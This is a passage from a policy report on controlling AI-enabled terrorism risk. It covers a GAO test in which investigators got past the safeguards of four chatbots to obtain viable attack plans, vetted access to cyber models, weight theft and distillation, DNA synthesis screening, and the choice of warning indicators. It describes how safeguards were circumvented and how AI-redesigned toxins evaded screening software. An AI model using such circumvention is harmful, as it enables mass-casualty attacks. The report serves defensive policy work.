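Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours, though GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators could not carry out the plans, so they worked with experts to decide which parts they could safely check, then checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). In an interview quoted in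 FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect.

All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards on all four with common techniques. Staff at one company told GAO that its platform had given harmless answers to about a third of the more than 300 prompts it received, refused another third and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

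Both accounts can be true, because a persistent user needs only a few successes. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. A provider therefore gains more by counting attempts than by making each refusal slightly more reliable. Around a hundred refused requests from one customer about bombs or substations form a conspicuous pattern, even if some of the customer's other requests got harmful answers.

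The test is good evidence that a determined person could defeat these safeguards in spring 2026. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because GAO had no comparison group using only the internet and ran each platform only once. GAO said that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms had assembled it within hours, where a person might have needed weeks or months. The test also left out biological weapons, for which several developers have added extra safeguards. Those safeguards may be harder to defeat, although most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information.

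All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the test. Between them, they also cited existing policies and layers of protection, and said that models make mistakes and no technology can stop every harmful use. Anthropic said it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", and objected to the comparison between models. That objection is fair, because each platform had only one run and the tasks differed, but it doesn't affect the finding that all four failed.

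GAO made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, called on Congress to act. FedScoop expects her to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress. Repeating the test without warning would be an obvious step, because it is otherwise hard for outsiders to check the companies' claims of improvement.

### False and stolen identities

Suspending an account does little if its owner can open another under a different name. Organised criminals and state agencies have the most practice at this. They can use logins stolen from real customers or sign up through a front company. Some may reach a model through another firm's product, and the AI provider may then see only that firm's account. GAO described a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled cyberattacker used several commercial AI services, so each provider probably saw only part of the campaign.

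The best evidence of a false identity comes from outside the conversation. A provider can look for accounts that share a payment card or a device, or that behave alike, and the real owner of a stolen account may notice strange activity. Better login security prevents many account thefts. Checking identity documents would stop more impostors, but millions of harmless users would have to give their documents to a private company, and some of them have good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks would also fail against a front company with real documents.

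When an attacker uses a stolen account, the hardest damage to reverse is to the investigation. By the time the provider realises the account was stolen, the attacker may have what he needs, and the records lead police to the victim of the theft.

A proportionate policy would require little of ordinary users and much more of anyone who wants to use sensitive functions. AI companies have started to do this in cybersecurity, where a defender checking a flaw and an intruder exploiting it make almost the same request to a model.

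### Vetted access to cyber models

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels of access in the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as of May 2026.

- Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malicious programs and checking that a repair works.
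- A smaller group, responsible for securing critical infrastructure, could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also carry out authorised test attacks.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for code to demonstrate a flaw that was already public. The default model refused and offered safer ways to check for the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it against a test service. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. Vetting at this level therefore determines who gets fewer refusals, and a stolen account is valuable because it gives an attacker the same access.

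OpenAI requires applicants to prove who they are. From June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing. OpenAI continues to block requests involving stolen passwords, hidden access or attacks on other people's systems. It expects to admit more users as it gets better at establishing who they are, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

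In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Willison (2026), who quoted the company's reasoning, Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

The first group of about 50 partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated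 that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its separate verification scheme for cyber users into one three-tier system, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### What defenders gained

Partners using the model for defense had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the total of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Many partners also used the model to write fixes and to check new software before release.

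Repairs are much harder to count. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

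It is far too pessimistic to take those figures literally, which would mean that clearing the remaining 35,700 or so findings would take almost a century at the average pace of 31 fixes a month. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of the criticism but points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and repairs it quietly, the ledger doesn't show it.

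The bottleneck has moved to verifying, disclosing and repairing software flaws, as Anthropic said in June. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they can't deal with problems nearly as fast as a model can report them. A government that wants more from programmes that use models to find flaws should probably pay for maintainers' time before it asks for more scanning. Until the flaws are repaired, the list of them is worth stealing.

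### The objection about concentrated power

Vetted access lets a private company decide whose systems get the best protection. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, complained in April that Anthropic had not published its membership criteria and that thousands of security teams, government agencies and independent researchers were left out. Several of the first partners were among the world's richest companies. They already have large security staffs, and early access to a powerful model may give them a commercial advantage over smaller rivals.

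Anthropic's figures support part of the complaint. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after the June expansion. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, that is about one partner for every thousand expected to need the tools.

The company said in its defence that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also chose partners whose software is widely used, so a repair at one of them can protect millions of people who never use the model. These are good reasons to begin with a short list, but they don't justify leaving the list to the company, which has customers to please and cannot know which regional hospital network or water utility matters most to a government. Public criteria, a way to appeal, and places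 reserved for organisations nominated by CISA and its counterparts abroad would help.

Governments also have privileged access to models. CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The centre needs these versions for testing and has to keep them secure.

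All such programmes are open to abuse by an insider, or by someone who steals an insider's login. If 200 partners each gave 50 employees access, 10,000 people could use the model. The provider can see their requests, but a malicious request from a security engineer looks much like the engineer's ordinary work. The employer is better placed to notice an engineer testing a system outside their job. Limiting access to named systems and set periods would reduce the opportunity for abuse, and the provider can revoke access at once. If the insider has already found a flaw and copied the details, defenders still have to repair it.

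### Open-weight models

People can run an open-weight model unobserved and remove its safeguards, so hardware is the main limit on an attacker. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, about thirty times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Running it requires buying or renting expensive machines. A rental company knows who is paying but normally can't see what the model writes. The hardware limit weakens as smaller models improve, and it doesn't stop a group that has its own servers.

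Open release has large benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model's inner workings, repeat one another's experiments and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. A hospital can use an open model on patient records without sending them to another company, and a power company can run one on a network with no internet connection. Security teams that haven't been admitted to a vetted programme can use one to scan their own software. Neither a provider nor a foreign government can switch the model off, which matters in every country that depends on American companies for hosted access.

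A website can remove a model's file once someone discovers a problem, but existing copies will keep working. That permanence is also the danger, as in the biological scenario of Wasil and colleagues.

Governments should test a model without its safeguards before its developer publishes the weights, because publication can't be reversed. The tests should estimate how much risk the release would add. If the added risk is low, withholding the model protects few people and deprives researchers of it. If the model would be clearly ahead in biology or cyberattack, the developer could first offer hosted access for some months, to see how people try to misuse it and give defenders time to prepare. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also helps, though outsiders may be able to restore part of the missing ability, as they did with Evo 2.

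ABC News reported in November 2026 that, according to the FBI, attackers had used an open-source AI tool to automate cyber intrusions. Such a tool can be a free program that directs a hosted model, so the case doesn't by itself show that the attackers used an open-weight model. Investigators should record which model the tool used, because a provider can cut off access to a hosted model.

### Stolen model weights

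A thief who copies a developer's unreleased weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring that run on the provider's computers. The model still has its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them, as with an open-weight model. Few attackers could steal weights, and the most likely are a capable state's intelligence service and an employee with the right access, perhaps working together.

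A state that steals a model probably wants it for espionage or to help its own industry, and would have little reason to pass it to terrorists. But it might leak the weights or lose them to another thief. If anyone then posts the weights online, they become an open-weight model that nobody assessed for release.

The developer's security staff have the best chance of noticing an attempt to steal a model's weights, with help from the cloud company that hosts the servers and from intelligence agencies that watch likely thieves. The staff can limit how many people may copy the weights and require two of them to approve each copy. Because the weights are a large file, the staff can also slow a theft by capping how much data leaves the machines that hold them. For example, if the weights fill 500 gigabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using that connection would need at least 50 days,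 which gives the staff many chances to notice. The cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

After a model is stolen, the developer can repair its security but can't disable the copy. The government then most needs a prompt and honest account of what was taken, so that it can bring forward the defences it had planned for an open release.

### Copying a model through its answers

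A rival can also reproduce much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In a technique called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but doing this to a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

Collecting a capable model's answers to train a copy can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens (fragments of text, typically a few characters each), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. Training the copy costs much more and takes specialist staff, so this route is practical for companies and states but not for a lone attacker. A lone attacker could benefit later if the copy is released with weak safeguards or as open weights.

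Even if a model refuses every dangerous request, another developer can still copy its general skill at programming and reasoning, which underlies much of its ability in cyberattack. The copy may lack the original's safeguards.

Only the provider can see the copying as it happens. It can look for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, limit how much each customer may ask, and withhold the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. None of this is reliable, since large legitimate customers also send many questions and a patient copier can use false accounts. Once someone else has the answers, the provider has only legal remedies, which are weak against a company abroad.

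### Specialised biological models

Specialised biological models are the least guarded, since anyone can download most of the leading ones that analysts rated potentially dangerous. Their developers are often university groups with no staff to monitor users and no commercial reason to hire any. Trained scientists are best able to exploit these models, because the output is a sequence or structure that the user has to know how to use. General-purpose models may widen that group by helping less experienced people run the software and interpret the results.

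Research funders and journals have more influence here than AI regulators do. They could require an assessment before release, and for the few tools that raise serious concern, they could ask the developer to keep the model on its own servers and check who uses it. Limiting access this way would slow some useful research, including work on vaccines, so it makes sense only for those few tools. Nobody can recall the tools already in circulation, so the next place to stop an attacker who has one is the supplier of custom DNA.

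### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a capable model only delays attackers, because other developers eventually reach the same capability and some of them publish their weights. One estimate from May 2026 put China's AI seven to eight months behind, and Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their strongest models. If that gap holds, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April 2026, between early November and early December. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

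Defenders who got access later had less time to find and fix flaws. On the earlier estimate, the first Glasswing partners had seven to eight months. The organisations invited in June, which included water and power companies, had five to six months, and any security team that first gained access through the October expansion had one to two. Suppose a flaw takes four weeks to find and confirm, six weeks to repair, and another sixteen weeks for hospitals to install the repair. The total is 26 weeks, so the June group would have had about enough time if it started on the first day and nothing went wrong.

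These dates are rough. The gap in cyberattack skill may be smaller or larger than the average gap across many skills. The best Chinese model may also be a hosted product, with an open version released later or never. American rivals can close the gap sooner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finding unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system by September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

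In early December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the leading American ones. They may have reached the April level, since the American models have also improved since then, but the gap doesn't prove it. Testing this would require removing the open model's refusals and comparing scores for finding unknown flaws in real programs, writing code that exploits them and linking the steps of an intrusion across a simulated network. General scores for coding or mathematics would not be enough. Government testers could run these tests on each major open release and publish at least whether it had passed the April level.

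Until a government has those results, it should plan as though attackers can already get a model as capable as Mythos Preview was in April. If this assumption proves too pessimistic, hospitals and utilities will have installed some security fixes earlier than necessary.

### A map of the routes

The table lists the bodies best placed to act in the United States, whether or not the law yet requires them to.

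| Route | Control points | Responsible bodies | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted account | Refusals, counts of repeated attempts, account bans | AI provider; CAISSI for testing safeguards; police once there are grounds | Answers already given |
| False or stolen identity | Login security, payment and device checks, identity checks for sensitive functions | AI provider; firms that resell access; banks; FBI | Answers already given, and time lost pursuing the wrong person |
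| Abuse of restricted access | Vetting, limits on systems and periods, logs of use | AI provider; the vetted user's employer; CISA for priorities; CAISSI for its own copies | Flaws already found and copied |
| Open-weight model | Tests before release, delayed release, records of rented computers | Developer; CAISSI; cloud companies | The release itself |
| Stolen weights | Limits on copying, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Developer; cloud company; FBI and intelligence agencies | The thief's copy |
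| Distillation | Limits on volume, detection of linked accounts, withholding detailed working | AI provider; Commerce Department for foreign companies | Answers already collected and models trained on them |
| Biological design model | Assessment before release, hosted access for the riskiest tools | Research funders; universities; journals; health agencies | Copies already downloaded |

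## Controlling the step from AI output to biological material

An AI model can give an attacker only text or data files. To turn these into a virus or a toxin, the attacker needs DNA with the right sequence, equipment, a laboratory and enough skill to make the procedures work. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed even when they were given the DNA, equipment and laboratory. DNA is the easiest of the four for a government to control, because most people have to buy it from a company. The company can check an order in the same way whether the design came from a hosted chatbot, a stolen model or an open-weight model, so the check still works after a model's safeguards have failed.

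*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes the fullest case for concentrating on DNA. It assesses more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic needs synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order also shows what the customer is trying to make. And long, accurate DNA is hard to produce, so only about 200 companies sell whole genes. Price is no longer a barrier. Researchers spent $300,000 building one virus from scratch in 2002, and the DNA for it would now cost less than $1,000.

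The control has limits even in principle. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the magazine *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

### Screening an order

A supplier starts synthesis screening by checking who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether the stated purpose makes sense, usually from publications, affiliations and sanctions lists.

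Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because the protein may still be recognisable after someone has changed the DNA. Government lists mostly name organisms and toxins, so an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had to work out which sequences belong on a screening list.

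A close match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine laboratories routinely order pieces of dangerous viruses. A specialist therefore looks at each flagged order and may ask the customer to explain it. In a hypothetical example, if a supplier received 100,000 orders a month, the software flagged 1% of them and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours a month, enough work for about three full-time reviewers.

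If the explanation doesn't satisfy the reviewer, the supplier refuses the order and should report it. Without a report, the customer is free to try another supplier. Suppliers should also keep records of completed orders, because after an outbreak investigators may need to identify who bought a particular sequence years earlier.

### Ways round the check

The simplest weakness is a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. Writers for IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 DNA suppliers of all kinds worldwide, of which only a small fraction publicly show that they screen, though some of the others may screen without publicizing it.

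IFP argues that screening can still work with one careless supplier, as long as attackers can't tell which one it is. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and an attacker picks a supplier at random. His chance of being caught is 18% if 20% of suppliers screen and 72% if 80% do. If he knows which suppliers screen, he can use one that doesn't, and the chance is zero in both cases. In IFP's own model, which also allows for deterrence and repeated attempts, patchy screening helps little, but the benefit rises rapidly once more than 50–60% of suppliers take part. IFP's target is for 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

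IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The US government is about to publish one because grant-holders need to know where they may buy. The risk is limited, since a supplier missing from the list may still screen, but the risk is a good reason to extend the screening duty to every supplier.

Split orders are harder to catch because a customer can divide a sequence among several suppliers so that none of them sees enough of it to become suspicious. Kevin Esvelt of MIT raised this objection to the new American policy, which doesn't require screening of the shortest pieces. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes and funds screening, but they concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that recent technical advances have made screening of gene-length orders insufficient on its own. The remedy is for suppliers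 to compare suspicious orders without revealing their customers' research to one another.

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there is no outside supplier to screen the order. Screening has to be built into the machine, which must not print until approved software has cleared the sequence. This is practical for new machines, but Gronvall worries about the large number already in use, because US policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs without requiring them to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

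Contract laboratories, and automated "cloud" laboratories that customers operate remotely, weaken another barrier, the need for manual skill, because their staff or robots carry out the client's instructions. When the laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier may see only a reputable business. US health department guidance, in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, already recommends that everyone who passes on DNA containing a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer. But the client may never receive any DNA, so the laboratory should also have to check its clients and the work they request. It is well placed to do this because it sees the whole experiment, not just the DNA order.

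### The redesigned toxins

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began asking whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software would miss it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the method to paraphrasing a sentence, because the tools change a protein's building blocks while trying to preserve its structure and active parts. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann started with one toxin. The full study, published in Science in October 2025, covered 72 legally controlled proteins and more than 70,000 redesigned sequences, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

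The team ran the sequences through four screening tools of the kind DNA suppliers use. The tools often recognised the natural toxins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One flagged about 23% of the variants, and another flagged less than a quarter. Microsoft told suppliers and software makers about the problem in confidence, and they spent ten months fixing it. After most of the makers upgraded their software, the average detection rate rose to 72%.

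More than a quarter of the variants still got through, but the share of working toxins that would get through may be different, because the 72% also counts variants that the team thought less likely to function. Nobody made any of the proteins, so the study exposed a hole in the software without showing that anyone could have used it to kill people. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, adds that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs may be impractical to make.

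Later work is mildly reassuring. Laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggest that the AI tools of the time could not easily change a protein enough to evade the repaired screening software while keeping it functional. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then cut the sequences for 5,505 proteins, nearly all of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four repaired screening tools performed well on fragments down to the shortest length that US policy covers, and the other two improved after upgrades. However, the team had chosen redesigns that at least three of the tools had already caught when whole. The result shows that cutting up a recognisable design doesn't hide it from good software, but it provides little evidence about designs that the software misses even when whole. Several of the researchers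 also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software.

Wittmann and colleagues expect better design tools to make this kind of matching less effective. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that software should predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins, but no such system was ready for daily use by July 2026. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how Google DeepMind has shown it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. A mark could help a supplier recognise the output of a cooperating developer's model, but an attacker can choose a model that doesn't add one. Customer checks don't depend on the design, so they become more important as sequence matching gets weaker.

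### The American rule and the Senate bill

American screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. A framework issued in 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the new policy's terms.

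Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with approved software. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the software, and the health department keeps the public list of suppliers with help from the agriculture department. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

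Like the AI Action Plan, the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties also depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will come in time, given the amount of work.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would put the duty on sellers.

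| | November 2026 policy | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, through their choice of supplier | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the United States |
| Checks on screening | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | Audits, and mock dangerous orders at random intervals |
| Reporting and records | Reports to federal authorities; records for at least eight years | No explicit duty to alert police or keep records |
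| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
| Durability | A later president can withdraw it | Only Congress can repeal it |

The bill also requires a shared system for detecting orders split across suppliers, which would close one of the worst gaps. It doesn't address reporting, which is a serious omission, though the Commerce Department might be able to fix this when it writes the regulations. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a House version, H.R. 10197, and to cover American suppliers' foreign customers as well. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027, and NTI hopes it will become law early in that Congress.

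### Britain, the EU, New Zealand and the limits of jurisdiction

Other governments are also moving towards mandatory screening. IFP reported in June 2026 that Britain had made it a priority in its biological security strategy. The EU has included screening in its Biotech Act, a package otherwise meant mostly to loosen regulation, and New Zealand has introduced legislation on screening. As of June 2026, none of them had a mandate in force. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises the British, American, New Zealand and EU frameworks for concentrating on listed pathogens, because someone could in theory build something harmful that resembles no listed pathogen.

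Critics object that a national law can't stop a purchase abroad. By IFP's count, 25% of gene-length DNA suppliers are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. If the United States and the EU both required screening, their rules would cover 36% of suppliers, well short of the level at which IFP's model shows much benefit. Adding China would bring the total to 69%. Leading Chinese suppliers have already taken significant steps, according to IFP, but a plan that depends on screening needs an agreement with Beijing or some other way to influence Chinese companies.

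Access to American customers may give foreign suppliers a reason to screen. The Senate bill would apply to a foreign company that sells to people in the United States. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also thinks this kind of commercial pressure could spread screening without a treaty. The pressure would not affect a supplier with no American customers, which is the kind an attacker would look for.

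### Cost and the influence of large companies

Free sequence-checking software already exists, so most of the cost lies in checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of those checks from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. Esvelt expects the American policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers. The Senate bill would reduce these burdens by speeding up review for established institutions and exempting plainly harmless products from customer checks.

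A British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits depend on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody knows, but they would still exceed the costs if they were only 30% of the estimate.

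Hopkins also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters, along with Aclid, which makes screening software. Large suppliers can absorb fixed costs more easily. A hypothetical $200,000 annual audit would add 20 cents to each order at a company with a million orders a year, and $20 at one with 10,000.

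The big suppliers reply that they already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that don't. The complaint is fair, and it explains why they would support a mandate even if they don't want to hurt small companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their companies also stand to benefit, since a strong check at the DNA supplier means that less depends on their own safeguards. The government can limit regulatory capture by approving any free screening tool that passes NIST's tests, charging small suppliers less for audits, and not letting companies that sell DNA or software make the final decision on which sequences to list.

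## Choosing warning indicators

A warning sign, such as a refused order for synthetic DNA, is useful only if officials have decided beforehand to watch for it, because they receive far more information than they can read. If they haven't agreed what an attack would look like, they can easily ignore a real one or panic over a harmless event.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls that in 2023, after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the sign of a pandemic would be sustained spread from person to person. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years and found no unusual rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. Under the same agreement, he would have had to raise the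 alarm if the numbers had been high.

### Working back from an attack

Intelligence analysts build indicators by writing an attack scenario, listing the steps the attacker has to complete, and asking what visible evidence each step would leave. In January 2022, for example, US officials noticed that Russia had moved blood supplies to its troops near Ukraine. The blood was a more informative sign than tanks because an army on exercise needs tanks but very little blood.

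The table applies the method to an invented attack, in which a small group uses AI to lock the computers of several hospitals.

| Step | What it makes visible | Who could see it | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an attack tool with a hosted model | Requests that keep returning to the same hospital software | AI provider | Weeks |
| Looking for hospitals with an unrepaired flaw | Similar probes at many hospitals | Hospital IT staff; CISA, if they tell it | Days |
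| Signing in with a stolen password | A login from an unfamiliar device | The hospital | Hours or days |
| Gaining wider powers and reaching the backups | New administrator accounts, altered backups | The hospital or its security contractor | Hours |
| Locking the computers | Staff lose access to records | Everyone | None |

The group could avoid leaving the trace in the first row by using an open-weight model, but it cannot attack a hospital's computers without interacting with them. Analysts therefore prefer to watch for steps that every version of a plot must include. In biology, the closest equivalent is obtaining DNA.

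This method finds only attacks that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a more disciplined way to imagine them. One group writes an account of an AI catastrophe, and a second group, with experience in estimating risk, judges how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The second group revises its estimates as real events occur.

Another approach is to assume that an attack has happened and ask what allowed it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

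A prediction is falsifiable if events could prove it wrong. "AI will make terrorists more dangerous" fits almost any outcome and gives an analyst nothing to look for. A prediction that the attackers will download their model from a public website gives an analyst a reason to spend less time on chatbot accounts and more on DNA suppliers. An attack planned through an ordinary chatbot account would prove it wrong. Because the Belfer predictions concern the first major attack, nobody can fully score them until one happens. They can help a planner decide where to look, but are much less useful for judging how close an attack is.

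### Five tests of an indicator

A scenario usually produces dozens of possible signs, and most of them aren't worth collecting. A good one passes five tests.

- It is observable. Somebody can detect it by lawful means, as a supplier can detect an order but not the customer's intentions.
- It is timely, which means that it appears while there is still something useful to do.
- It is specific. It turns up much more often when there is a plot than when there isn't.
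- It is hard to fake or avoid. A false name on a chatbot account costs almost nothing, whereas growing a virus without any laboratory is impossible.
- It has an owner, a named person who checks it regularly and knows what a normal week looks like.

The number of accounts an AI company bans is observable and has an owner, but it isn't specific to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries the company doesn't serve, and one network of fake accounts can add thousands. An alarm set for a doubling of bans would have gone off, probably for reasons that had little to do with weapons. A separate count of weapons-related bans would be better, although it would also rise whenever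 the company improved its filters.

Indicators also go out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a sophisticated cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of a well-resourced attacker, because AI now supplies much of the skill. It also describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious programs whenever security software recognised them. Lists of known malicious files quickly become less useful against such an operation.

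### Five families of indicators

Most useful signs belong to one of five families. Lead time is the interval between the sign and the harm.

| Family | Example | Data source | Usual lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | With a new model's help, novices finish laboratory work that defeated earlier groups | Developers, CAISSI, the UK AI Security Institute, independent trials | Months or years |
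| How widely the capability has spread | An open-weight model matches a restricted one on cyber tests | Government tests; developers' reports of copying | Months |
| What suspicious users ask and attempt | After several refusals, an account returns with the same project broken into pieces | AI providers | Weeks or months, occasionally hours |
| What they buy or order | A customer with no institution orders part of a listed pathogen | DNA suppliers, equipment sellers, customs, banks | Days to months |
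| Early harm | Several hospitals admit patients with the same rare illness | Hospitals, public-health laboratories, network operators | Hours or days before the harm spreads |

On capability, Panjabi watches for evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to get past experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. He also watches for evidence that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience dangerous work requires. Laboratory trials like Active Site's could show either.

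Copying a model, by training another on its answers, is one sign that its capabilities are spreading. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of training its own models on more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak, the traffic came from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and approached 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's research found that copying can pass on dangerous biological or cyber ability even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. The claim about Alibaba is an accusation against a competitor, and outsiders cannot see the account records. Government testers can get better evidence by measuring what the suspected copies can do.

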